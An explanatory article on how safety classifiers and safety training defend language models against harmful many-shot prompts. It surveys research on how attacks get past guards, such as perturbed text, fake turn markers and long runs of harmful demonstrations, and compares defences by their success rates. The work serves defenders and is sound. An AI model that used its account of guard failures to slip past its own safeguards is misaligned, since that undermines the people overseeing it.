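# Safety classifiers and safety training against harmful few-shot prompts, and how they fail on altered text

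## What stands between a harmful prompt and an answer

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies offer these models to the public through chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, but don't want them to help with harmful tasks such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. The companies' two main defences are safety training, which teaches the answering model to refuse harmful requests, and guard models, which are separate classifiers, often smaller language models, that label a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to prevent.

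A few-shot prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate. Most few-shot prompts are harmless. For example, a model given "cat: chat, dog: chien, horse:" will probably answer "cheval", even though the prompt never mentions French. Some jailbreaks use a harmful few-shot prompt, whose examples, called harmful demonstrations, show an assistant complying with harmful requests. The user's own request comes after these examples, which make the model more likely to comply with it too. Researchers call a prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples a many-shot prompt.

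### Same request, different text

Before a prompt reaches the answering model, or a guard model built from a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelled word tends to break into several. If someone asks when the "l i b r a r y" opens, the model receives tokens for the separate letters, though a person still reads the usual word.

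A character-level perturbation changes letters, spacing or symbols but leaves the request understandable. Examples include "Waht time does the libary open?" and a version that replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. A structural perturbation changes how a request is worded, encoded, divided or placed in its context. The library question could be asked indirectly, as in "When is the earliest I could come in and borrow a book?" It could also be written in Morse code, split across two messages, or placed in the middle of a long letter about gardening. A librarian would give the same answer to every version, but a defence may treat them differently.

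### One prompt, four checks

Suppose a user sends a prompt with several harmful demonstrations, followed by a request for help with a toxin. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts guards against jailbreaks by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. A full system usually has all three kinds, plus a later review.

The input check runs first. It uses the prompt and perhaps the earlier conversation, so it can't take into account how the answering model would respond. If it flags the prompt, the system can block it, though operators have gentler options. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). For its Fable 5 model, a flag sends the request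 to Opus 5, a model less skilled in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user still gets a reply, but from a model that is less useful to someone with bad intentions.

If our prompt passes, it reaches the answering model, whose safety training determines whether it refuses, helps with a harmless part of the request, or complies. This protection varies greatly between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, with the production guards switched off. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra, because attacker models had written the prompts to get past older GPT models. Still, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, so Astra had not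 simply memorised the attacks.

The guards and the model are separate, so a company can change one without changing the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, released under two names. The public gets Fable, which has strict guards on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get Mythos, which has looser ones. The same question can therefore be blocked on Fable but get through on Mythos.

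Some safeguards act while the model is still generating its answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. OpenAI's system pauses the text on the user's screen when it detects a worrying pattern in the activations, and a separate classifier checks the content. If that check confirms the content is harmful, generation stops; otherwise the text resumes.

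The output check can read the model's answer, which the input check could not. If a user asks in Morse code and the model replies in plain English, the output check has plain text to read. This helps less when the answer is disguised too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates them, so it can stop a reply partway through.

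Review after an answer has been sent cannot take it back, but it can take more time and cover more than one conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for a reply, so they can use slower and more expensive models. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and reviews each account's summaries together, which can reveal a pattern that no single message would show. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person, and may restrict or ban them.

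The value of this last stage depends on how an attacker would use the system. Anthropic assumes in its report that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and OpenAI makes a similar argument about repeated troubleshooting. On that assumption, someone who gets one answer past the safeguards and then loses the account has made little progress. Anthropic concedes that protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

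### Two kinds of error and one dial

A guard model's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it passes as safe. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, that it flags as harmful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives figures that imply false negative rates for each stage of monitoring, on a set of deliberately difficult cases. In biology, the monitor missed 12.3% of harmful cases when it judged prompts, 10.3% when it judged answers, and 5.2% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 28.4%, 19.0% and 18.4%. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of cases in biology and 5.4% in cybersecurity. The overall rates are three to four times as high, if "overall" counts a case as missed only when both checks missed it, presumably because the two checks tend to miss the same cases.

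Most guard models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator sets a decision threshold above which a prompt is flagged. Suppose five harmless prompts score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.65, and five harmful ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Moving the threshold changes which of these prompts are flagged, even though the classifier stays the same.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts passed | False negative rate | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
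|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

No threshold gets every case right, because a harmless prompt scores 0.65 while two harmful ones score 0.35 and 0.60. With this overlap, the operator can only choose between blocking more harmless prompts and letting more harmful ones through. Reducing both errors requires a classifier that separates the two groups better.

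Deployed systems show both kinds of change. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent but close to harmful ones. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the guards blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it, and fallbacks to the weaker model on biology questions dropped by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests, so the drop did not come only from a looser threshold.

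The results of a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio look more like a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing benign ones. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. These are different models with different safeguards, so the change didn't come from simply making one system stricter.

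### Why rare harm makes strict guards expensive

A false positive rate of 4.7% would be intolerable across all of a chat system's traffic. The rate would probably be lower there, because SecureBio's benign requests were meant to test a sensitive subject and most ordinary conversations don't involve one. But even a very low false positive rate causes problems when almost all users are innocent.

In a hypothetical set of one million exchanges, 10 are harmful. A classifier flags 500 exchanges (0.05%), including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The other 491 flags are mistakes, so only 1.8% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier's false negative rate is only 10% and its false positive rate is just under 0.05%.

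The general formula has three ingredients. Write $b$ for the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{b\,(1-\text{FNR})}{b\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of 10, about 65% of flags would be correct. The two error rates are the same, so the increase comes entirely from harmful exchanges being more common.

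Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 10 harmful exchanges and the 9 catches are invented, though low base rates are realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 86 in every million of the model's conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. That figure counts bad answers rather than bad requests, and requests for help with weapons may well be rarer or more common than that.

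If the operator also wants to catch the tenth harmful exchange and has to lower the threshold until the number of flags doubles to 1,000, the guard catches one more harmful exchange and blocks 499 more harmless ones. These extra blocks limit how strict a guard can be. An earlier system had this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. At that rate, a million exchanges would bring 3,800 additional refusals, and even if all 10 harmful exchanges were among them, fewer than 0.3% would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues say that refusal rate and the computing cost made the system hard to deploy.

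Engineers often choose an acceptable false positive rate first. In their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues typically set the threshold so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get through. A classifier can flag more traffic when a flag doesn't lead directly to a refusal. The first stage of their final system, a probe, flags about 5.5% of traffic, which would be far too much to refuse, and a second, more thorough classifier then checks what the probe flagged.

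### Getting past the guard and getting help

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a guarded system as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the answering model produces something harmful. They separately measure the share of attempts that the guard lets through and the attack success rate, which is the share of all attempts that obtain the harmful result, as scored by a stated judge (a person or, more often, another model with a grading scheme). If an input guard lets through 60% of a set of altered prompts and the model gives harmful help on a quarter of those, the attack success rate is 15%.

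An attack's measured success rate depends a lot on how answers are judged. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful would give a higher rate for the same attack.

An attempt that gets past the guard can still fail, mainly because the answering model refuses or because the disguise confuses it. Cunningham and colleagues measured the confusion on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard but harmless science questions, using two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain form, but 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. Since the questions contained nothing to refuse, the drop is mostly a loss of ability.

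Something similar happened to human testers in a public challenge that Anthropic describes in its 2025 safeguards report. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four did so on all eight. The answers testers got were usually less detailed than those of a model that doesn't refuse, though partly because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

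This loss of performance is not reliable protection, however. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, and tried the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI added mitigations against that attack. In this case, nearly all the protection came from blocking rather than from the jailbreak confusing the model.

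## How harmful examples sway a model, and what counters them

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after two English words paired with their French translations, a model can infer that it should translate "horse" into French. Harmful few-shot prompts exploit this ability. In early 2023 they had to be short, because a typical model could process only about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. Within about a year some models could process the length of several novels, which left room for hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

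In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how the number of harmful demonstrations in a prompt affects a model's compliance. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently. GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of the period were vulnerable too. All these models are long out of date, but the study still matters because it gives a formula for how compliance grows with the number of demonstrations. Defenders can use the formula to tell whether a defence stops the attack or only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

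### The many-shot curve

Counting harmful answers is a poor way to study an attack that rarely works, because most attempts produce nothing to count. Anil and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer, and took the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 in 100 becomes 4.6 and a probability of 1 in 10 becomes 2.3, so a lower number means a more successful attack. Averaged over many requests, the numbers followed a power law:

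$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmful demonstrations, and $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as $n$ grows. $K$ is a floor that the average cannot fall below, however many demonstrations there are.

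If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, safety training that doubles $C$ forces an attacker to use four times as many demonstrations for the same chance of success. This makes the attack harder, but the extra demonstrations can still fit if the model accepts long enough prompts. If training instead brought $\alpha$ close to zero, adding demonstrations would barely raise the chance of success.

Anil and colleagues tracked how the curve changed during safety training. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, both raised $C$, so a harmful request with few or no demonstrations became less likely to work. Neither method lowered $\alpha$. The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them on up to 30. $C$ rose again, but $\alpha$ and $K$ barely changed.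 Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A delay may be enough if the prompt needed to overcome it is too long for the model's context window. Anil and colleagues accept this, but they found that combining the demonstrations with other jailbreak techniques let an attacker use a shorter prompt.

They found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. If the same mechanism produces both patterns, a defence that stops a model from learning from harmful demonstrations might also stop it from learning from harmless ones. People use few-shot prompts for plenty of ordinary work, so any defence should also be judged by how much it disrupts that work.

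Changing the prompt worked much better than changing the model. With 205 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 61% of a set of requests involving deception. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the rate to 2%. Anthropic credits this drop to methods that classify and modify prompts, but the technique in the paper only adds warning text and has no classifier to decide which prompts need it. The result therefore supports modifying prompts but is little evidence about how well harmful ones can be detected. Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on harmless prompts to future work. They also measured the 2% rate against the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the warnings might do better.

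### Demonstrations as evidence

Why should examples in a prompt override months of training? One explanation is that the model uses them as evidence about which task it is doing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, write this as a Bayesian update. Let $\theta$ stand for a possible task, such as "answer as a careful assistant" or "answer everything, however harmful". $P(\theta)$ is the weight that task has before the model reads any examples. After a set $F$ of $k$ examples, each with a request $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, the weight becomes

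$$P(\theta \mid F) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

Tasks that make the examples likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The probability of an answer $r$ to a new request $q$ is then an average over the tasks:

$$P(r \mid q, F) = \int P(r \mid q, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid F)\,d\theta.$$

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, simplify this to two ways of answering. They write the model as a mixture $P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S$, where $P_H$ produces harmful answers, $P_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$ is the initial weight on harm. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small but probably never zero. They also assume that each harmful demonstration is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$, for some positive number $\Delta$. It follows that after $k$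 demonstrations

$$\text{odds of harmful mode} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 0.001 and each demonstration doubles the odds. Ten demonstrations then raise the odds from 1:999 to about even. If safety training halves $\lambda$, the attacker needs only one more demonstration, a delay like the one Anil and colleagues observed.

The same reasoning suggests that refusals in the prompt should push the other way. Wei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is enough to have

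$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

harmful demonstrations to bring the expected harmfulness of an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the fully harmful mode. For refusals, $\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ replaces $\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}$. With the invented numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that makes 15 harmful demonstrations or 5 refusals. Refusals have the advantage because the model already leans towards safety. But this result assumes that the refusals don't have to compete with anything. If a prompt also contains 205 harmful demonstrations, and each example carries equal weight, it would take roughly as many refusals to cancel them out.

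This account is simplified in several ways. Real models don't have exactly two modes. Wei and colleagues also assume that earlier conversation has no effect on the answer within a mode, which is doubtful for systems that use context in almost everything they do. And if every demonstration multiplies the odds by at least a fixed amount, the remaining distance to full compliance should shrink exponentially. Anil and colleagues measured a power law, which is slower, so later demonstrations must add less than earlier ones. The two-mode version therefore explains the direction of the effect but not its speed. The general formula, which allows many possible tasks, doesn't require an exponential curve.

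### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare a many-shot prompt to malicious fine-tuning, which is extra training on harmful examples. Someone with access to the original weights $\Theta_0$ could train on $N$ harmful pairs and get

$$\Theta_{\text{harm}} = \Theta_0 - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x_i), y_i\big).$$

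The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model $M$ assigns a low probability to the harmful answer $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, so moving the weights in the opposite direction makes the harmful answer more likely. The constant $\beta$ is the step size.

A prompt leaves the stored weights alone. However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues build on mathematical work in which the text a model has already read acts like a small, temporary change to the weights of a layer. They treat harmful demonstrations as a training step of this kind, and write the resulting shift in the activations $Z$ for a request $x$ as

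$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\,J(x)\,\bar{g}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration $i$, so the average $\bar{g}$ gives the implied change in the weights. $J(x)$ measures how much the activations respond to such a change, and the constant $\eta$ is an effective step size.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume their central comparison rather than prove it, because they define the activations after the demonstrations as the activations after a gradient step. They then use a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line and drops terms in $\eta^2$. This is accurate only for small steps, and turning a refusal into a full answer may take a larger one. The formula also averages over the $N$ demonstrations, so if they all push in a similar direction, adding more won't increase the shift unless $\eta$ grows too.

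The researchers also measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models with about 8 and 7 billion weights. They first gave each model harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations and found the two directions in which the activations varied most, which mainly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request. After one demonstration, the activations were still mostly on the side of the harmful requests, which the models refuse. They moved steadily toward the harmless side as demonstrations were added, and were entirely on that side after 16.

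This fits the comparison with fine-tuning, but the activations would presumably also move if the model increasingly inferred that its task is to answer everything. A stronger test of the comparison would be to fine-tune a model on the same demonstrations and check whether its activations move in the same direction.

### Harmless demonstrations are different evidence

Harmful examples may teach a model only that "this assistant complies". If so, harmless questions with helpful answers should sway it as much as harmful questions with compliant answers. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 4 to 128 demonstrations, varied the share that were harmful, and followed them with one of 1,404 harmful requests. A guard model then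 classified each reply as a refusal or not.

The two kinds of demonstration had different effects in every model. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied with any mix, and changing the mix made only a small difference, so not every recent model follows the steep curve from 2024.

To separate the two influences, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

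$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{comply}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1),$$

where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless demonstrations reduce compliance with harmful requests. It was −0.20 for Gemma and −0.18 for Llama. For OLMo it was indistinguishable from zero, and for GPT-OSS it was slightly positive, at 0.03. According to this fit, adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt that had none halves the odds that Gemma complies, but raises them by about 12% for GPT-OSS.

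The evidence account easily explains OLMo's behaviour. A careful assistant and a reckless one would both answer a harmless question, so seeing one answered is not evidence for either. For Gemma and Llama, Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations strengthen the impression of an ordinary, well-behaved assistant.

OLMo's developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training, which let Dai and Patel see when the pattern arose. After supervised training, harmless demonstrations made OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests ($\beta_2$ was 0.09). The effect disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This result comes from one model family, so preference training may not have the same effect in others.

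They also found that the order of the demonstrations matters, which neither explanation, as written, accounts for. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, models complied less often when the harmless ones came last, next to the request. Compliance differed between the two orders by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. One formula multiplies probabilities and the other adds gradients, so both give the same result in any order. Text near the end of a prompt seems to carry extra weight that both formulas leave out.

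Dai and Patel also checked whether models copied the opening phrase of the answers in the demonstrations. Llama copied a neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never copied a phrase when refusing. Llama's behaviour is mildly encouraging for defenders because it shows that a model can follow the format of examples while rejecting their content. A model may therefore be able to keep some in-context learning without accepting all of it.

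### Refusals before the request

One defence against harmful demonstrations is to add demonstrations of refusal. Wei and colleagues' "in-context defence" puts one or two harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's prompt. It cut the success rate of one jailbreak on Llama 2 from 21% to 0%. That jailbreak added a string of text to the request and used no harmful demonstrations, so the refusals did not have to outweigh any.

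Two later papers tested the defence against harmful demonstrations while promoting defences of their own: the paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, and *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025). Their results and those of the earlier test by Anil and colleagues are mixed.

| Test | Model | Harmful demonstrations | Attack success, no defence | With refusals first |
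|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% | 54% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 34.5% | 14.5% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 32.8% | 23.8% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 50 | 69.0% | 22.5% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% | 9.8% |

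The evidence account predicts the small effect against 205 demonstrations. The Llama results are harder to explain, because refusals removed more than half of the successes against 50 demonstrations but only about an eighth against a supposedly shorter prompt. The tests used different demonstrations and different judges, and either could have affected the results. A few fixed refusals are not a reliable defense against a long harmful prompt.

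Fixed refusals also work poorly against attacks they do not illustrate. When Chen, Wei and colleagues tried one such jailbreak, the refusals lowered its average success rate only from 53.4% to 40.8%, and on Qwen the rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. An attacker who designed a prompt to get past the defence would presumably do at least as well. The newest model in the table is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced.

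These defenses seem to do little harm to ordinary use. Wei and colleagues found no loss on general language tests and less than 2% extra computation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured drops of at most 1.5 points across seven tests of mathematics, science, conversation and long documents. None of these tests isolates whether a user's own harmless examples still set the pattern when refusals come before them, which matters most here.

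### One refusal after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues move the refusal to the end. Their defence, SafeEnd, appends one short exchange after the user's request, in which an assistant refuses a harmful question. The exchange is the same for every prompt. In their notation, the harmful demonstrations shift the activations by $\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}$ and the refusal shifts them back:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

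SafeEnd works far better than putting refusals at the start. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper is inconsistent about the length of these prompts. It labels the results as using 32 demonstrations, but in a separate test of length, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and Qwen reaches 39.5% only at 256. This casts doubt on the figures without the defence more than on the defence itself, because success with SafeEnd stayed at around 4% or lower from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

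The explanation is weaker than the results. Llama and similar models process text from left to right, so text added after the request can affect only the tokens that follow, including the answer. It can't change the activations of the request itself, although the equation seems to imply that it does.

The refusal's placement is also a problem for the theory. If the two shifts simply added up, the refusal should work about equally well anywhere in the prompt. On Llama, however, attack success was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because safety training has made its signal unusually strong and concentrated. But the same refusal did very little at the start of the prompt, so position must account for much of the benefit. This agrees with Dai and Patel's findings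 on order.

Two of the tested attacks adjust to the model's replies over several turns. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests. This is surprising because the judge was a guard model that makes mistakes of its own. An adaptive attacker would not only respond to the conversation, as these attacks do, but also know that the system appends a fixed refusal and what it says. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers.

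With SafeEnd, the model still seems to answer the user's question rather than the appended one. Llama's average score over seven general and long-document tests fell only from 33.9 to 33.6. Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, barely changed in three of four comparisons, but it doubled for Qwen on one set of everyday questions, from 1.6% to 3.2%. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds of delay. The researchers give no separate result for harmless few-shot prompts. These deserve a test because SafeEnd places an unrelated example where examples seem to have the most influence.

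### Fine-tuning, and removing false turns

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combined input sanitising with training, which Anil and colleagues had found to raise the curve without flattening it. Chat software uses special markers to show a model where each turn begins and who is speaking. If a user's message contains such markers, an invented conversation can look real. Sanitising strips these markers from the message before the model sees it.

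Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples. Some were harmful few-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal. Half of these prompts used the real markers, and half used plain-text substitutes, because an attacker who knows about the sanitiser could switch to those. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

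With 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user, the original model gave an appropriate reply 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored it. The fine-tuned model did so 97% or 100% of the time. On one set of harmful questions, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%.

Sanitising alone accounted for much of this effect. When the attacker had to use substitute markers, even the original model replied appropriately to 99% or 100% of the harmful questions, though to fewer than half of the insult prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the 8-billion-parameter model had trouble following the unfamiliar markers. A stronger model might follow them, in which case sanitising would offer less protection.

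Ackerman and Panickssery also found that fine-tuning flattened the many-shot curve and often removed its slope altogether, contrary to Anil and colleagues. They attribute this to including the substitute markers in the training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions (65 for insults) and tested on at most 48. A curve can be flat over the lengths used in training and still fall at longer ones. On one set of questions, where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times as much text as their tests allowed, but many current models accept far more.

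This study directly tested whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples in its prompt. The researchers gave it strings of ones and zeros paired with matching strings of "evens" and "odds", and no instructions, so it could learn the task only from the examples. It did as well as the original model. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test hardly changed.

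The one clear drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long harmless conversations, where the AI judges preferred the original model's reply 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery think the training made the model's style less explanatory, and that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this. These results all come from one small model. The test is partly adaptive because the substitute markers are meant to get around the sanitiser, but no attack in the study was designed to defeat the fine-tuning itself.

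### Looking up a relevant refusal

A fixed refusal example may have little in common with a given attack, so Chen, Wei and colleagues keep a store of 50,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In their method, called safety context retrieval, a separate model finds the stored requests most similar to each new prompt, and the system puts up to four of them, with their answers, in the context. If defenders discover a new jailbreak, they can add examples of it to the store without retraining anything.

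The average success rate of prompts with 50 harmful demonstrations fell from 45.4% to 7.4% across three small models, compared with 20.3% for fixed refusals. It fell to 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but only to 14.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Success rates also fell for two attacks that automatically rewrite a prompt until it works, from 33.3% to 15.9% for one and from 29.8% to 10.1% for the other.

The defence is meant for attacks that defenders have already identified. For each of three new types of attack, the researchers added 100 examples to the store and then tested different prompts of the same type. Average attack success fell from 13.3% to 0%, from 53.4% to 20.4%, and from 58.3% to 9.7%. These results show that a defender can respond quickly once a jailbreak is known, but they don't show what happens before then. Of the attacks tested, the rewriting attacks are the closest to an adaptive attacker, and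 they succeeded most often among attacks with no examples in the store. An attacker who targeted the lookup itself, for instance by making it return irrelevant refusals, would be a harder test.

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that their method leaves ordinary performance intact, and on average it did, but individual scores changed more. On a coding test, Llama fell from 61.6% to 57.3% while Qwen rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. Qwen's gain of almost 12 points from reading refusals probably reflects noise in the test more than better coding. The extra computation is a clearer drawback. The lookup model nearly doubled the memory needed, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, and a run of test questions took 81.4 seconds, up from 48.9. The researchers did not separately test harmless few-shot prompts, although the system would insert refusals into those as well.

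### Examples combined with a system prompt

In a deployed product, examples usually appear alongside a system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether each makes the other more effective. They compared a prompt that defines a role (roughly, "you are a safe assistant") with one that defines a task ("your task is to give safe answers"). They paired each prompt with either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. They applied six fixed jailbreak techniques to 520 harmful requests and had a guard model judge the answers.

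On Qwen3-8B, the role prompt alone raised the share of safe answers from 75.6% to 98.8%, and the task prompt alone raised it to 93.1%. Adding examples changed these shares by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Role + harmless examples | Role + refusals | Task + harmless examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
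| Llama-2-7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues' main finding is that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. They report that adding harmless examples to a role prompt produced an average gain of 2.0 points, while adding them to a task prompt produced an average loss of 6.6 points and a worst loss of 21.2. For refusals, the average gain was 2.2 points and the average loss was 8.7.

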